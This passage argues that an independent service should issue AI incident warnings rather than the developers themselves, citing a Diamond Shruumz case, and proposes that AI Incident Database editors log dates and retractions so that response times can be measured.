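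The harm from a late warning is harder to see than the harm from a false alarm. Nobody can identify the person whom an earlier Diamond Shruumz warning would have saved, but at least one Arizona patient had needed treatment two months before the investigation began. A company that finds a fault in its own model also has a commercial reason to delay, because a false alarm would hurt its business, while the harm from a late warning would fall on its users. This is a good argument for letting an independent service issue warnings.

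Such a service should record when it warned wrongly and when it warned too late. If it never retracts a warning, it is probably waiting too long to issue them. Atherton and McGregor already let AIID's editors attach a response, such as an investigation or a correction, to an incident after publishing it. If editors also entered the date of each step on the ladder, researchers could measure how long a developer took to reply and how often the service retracted a warning.
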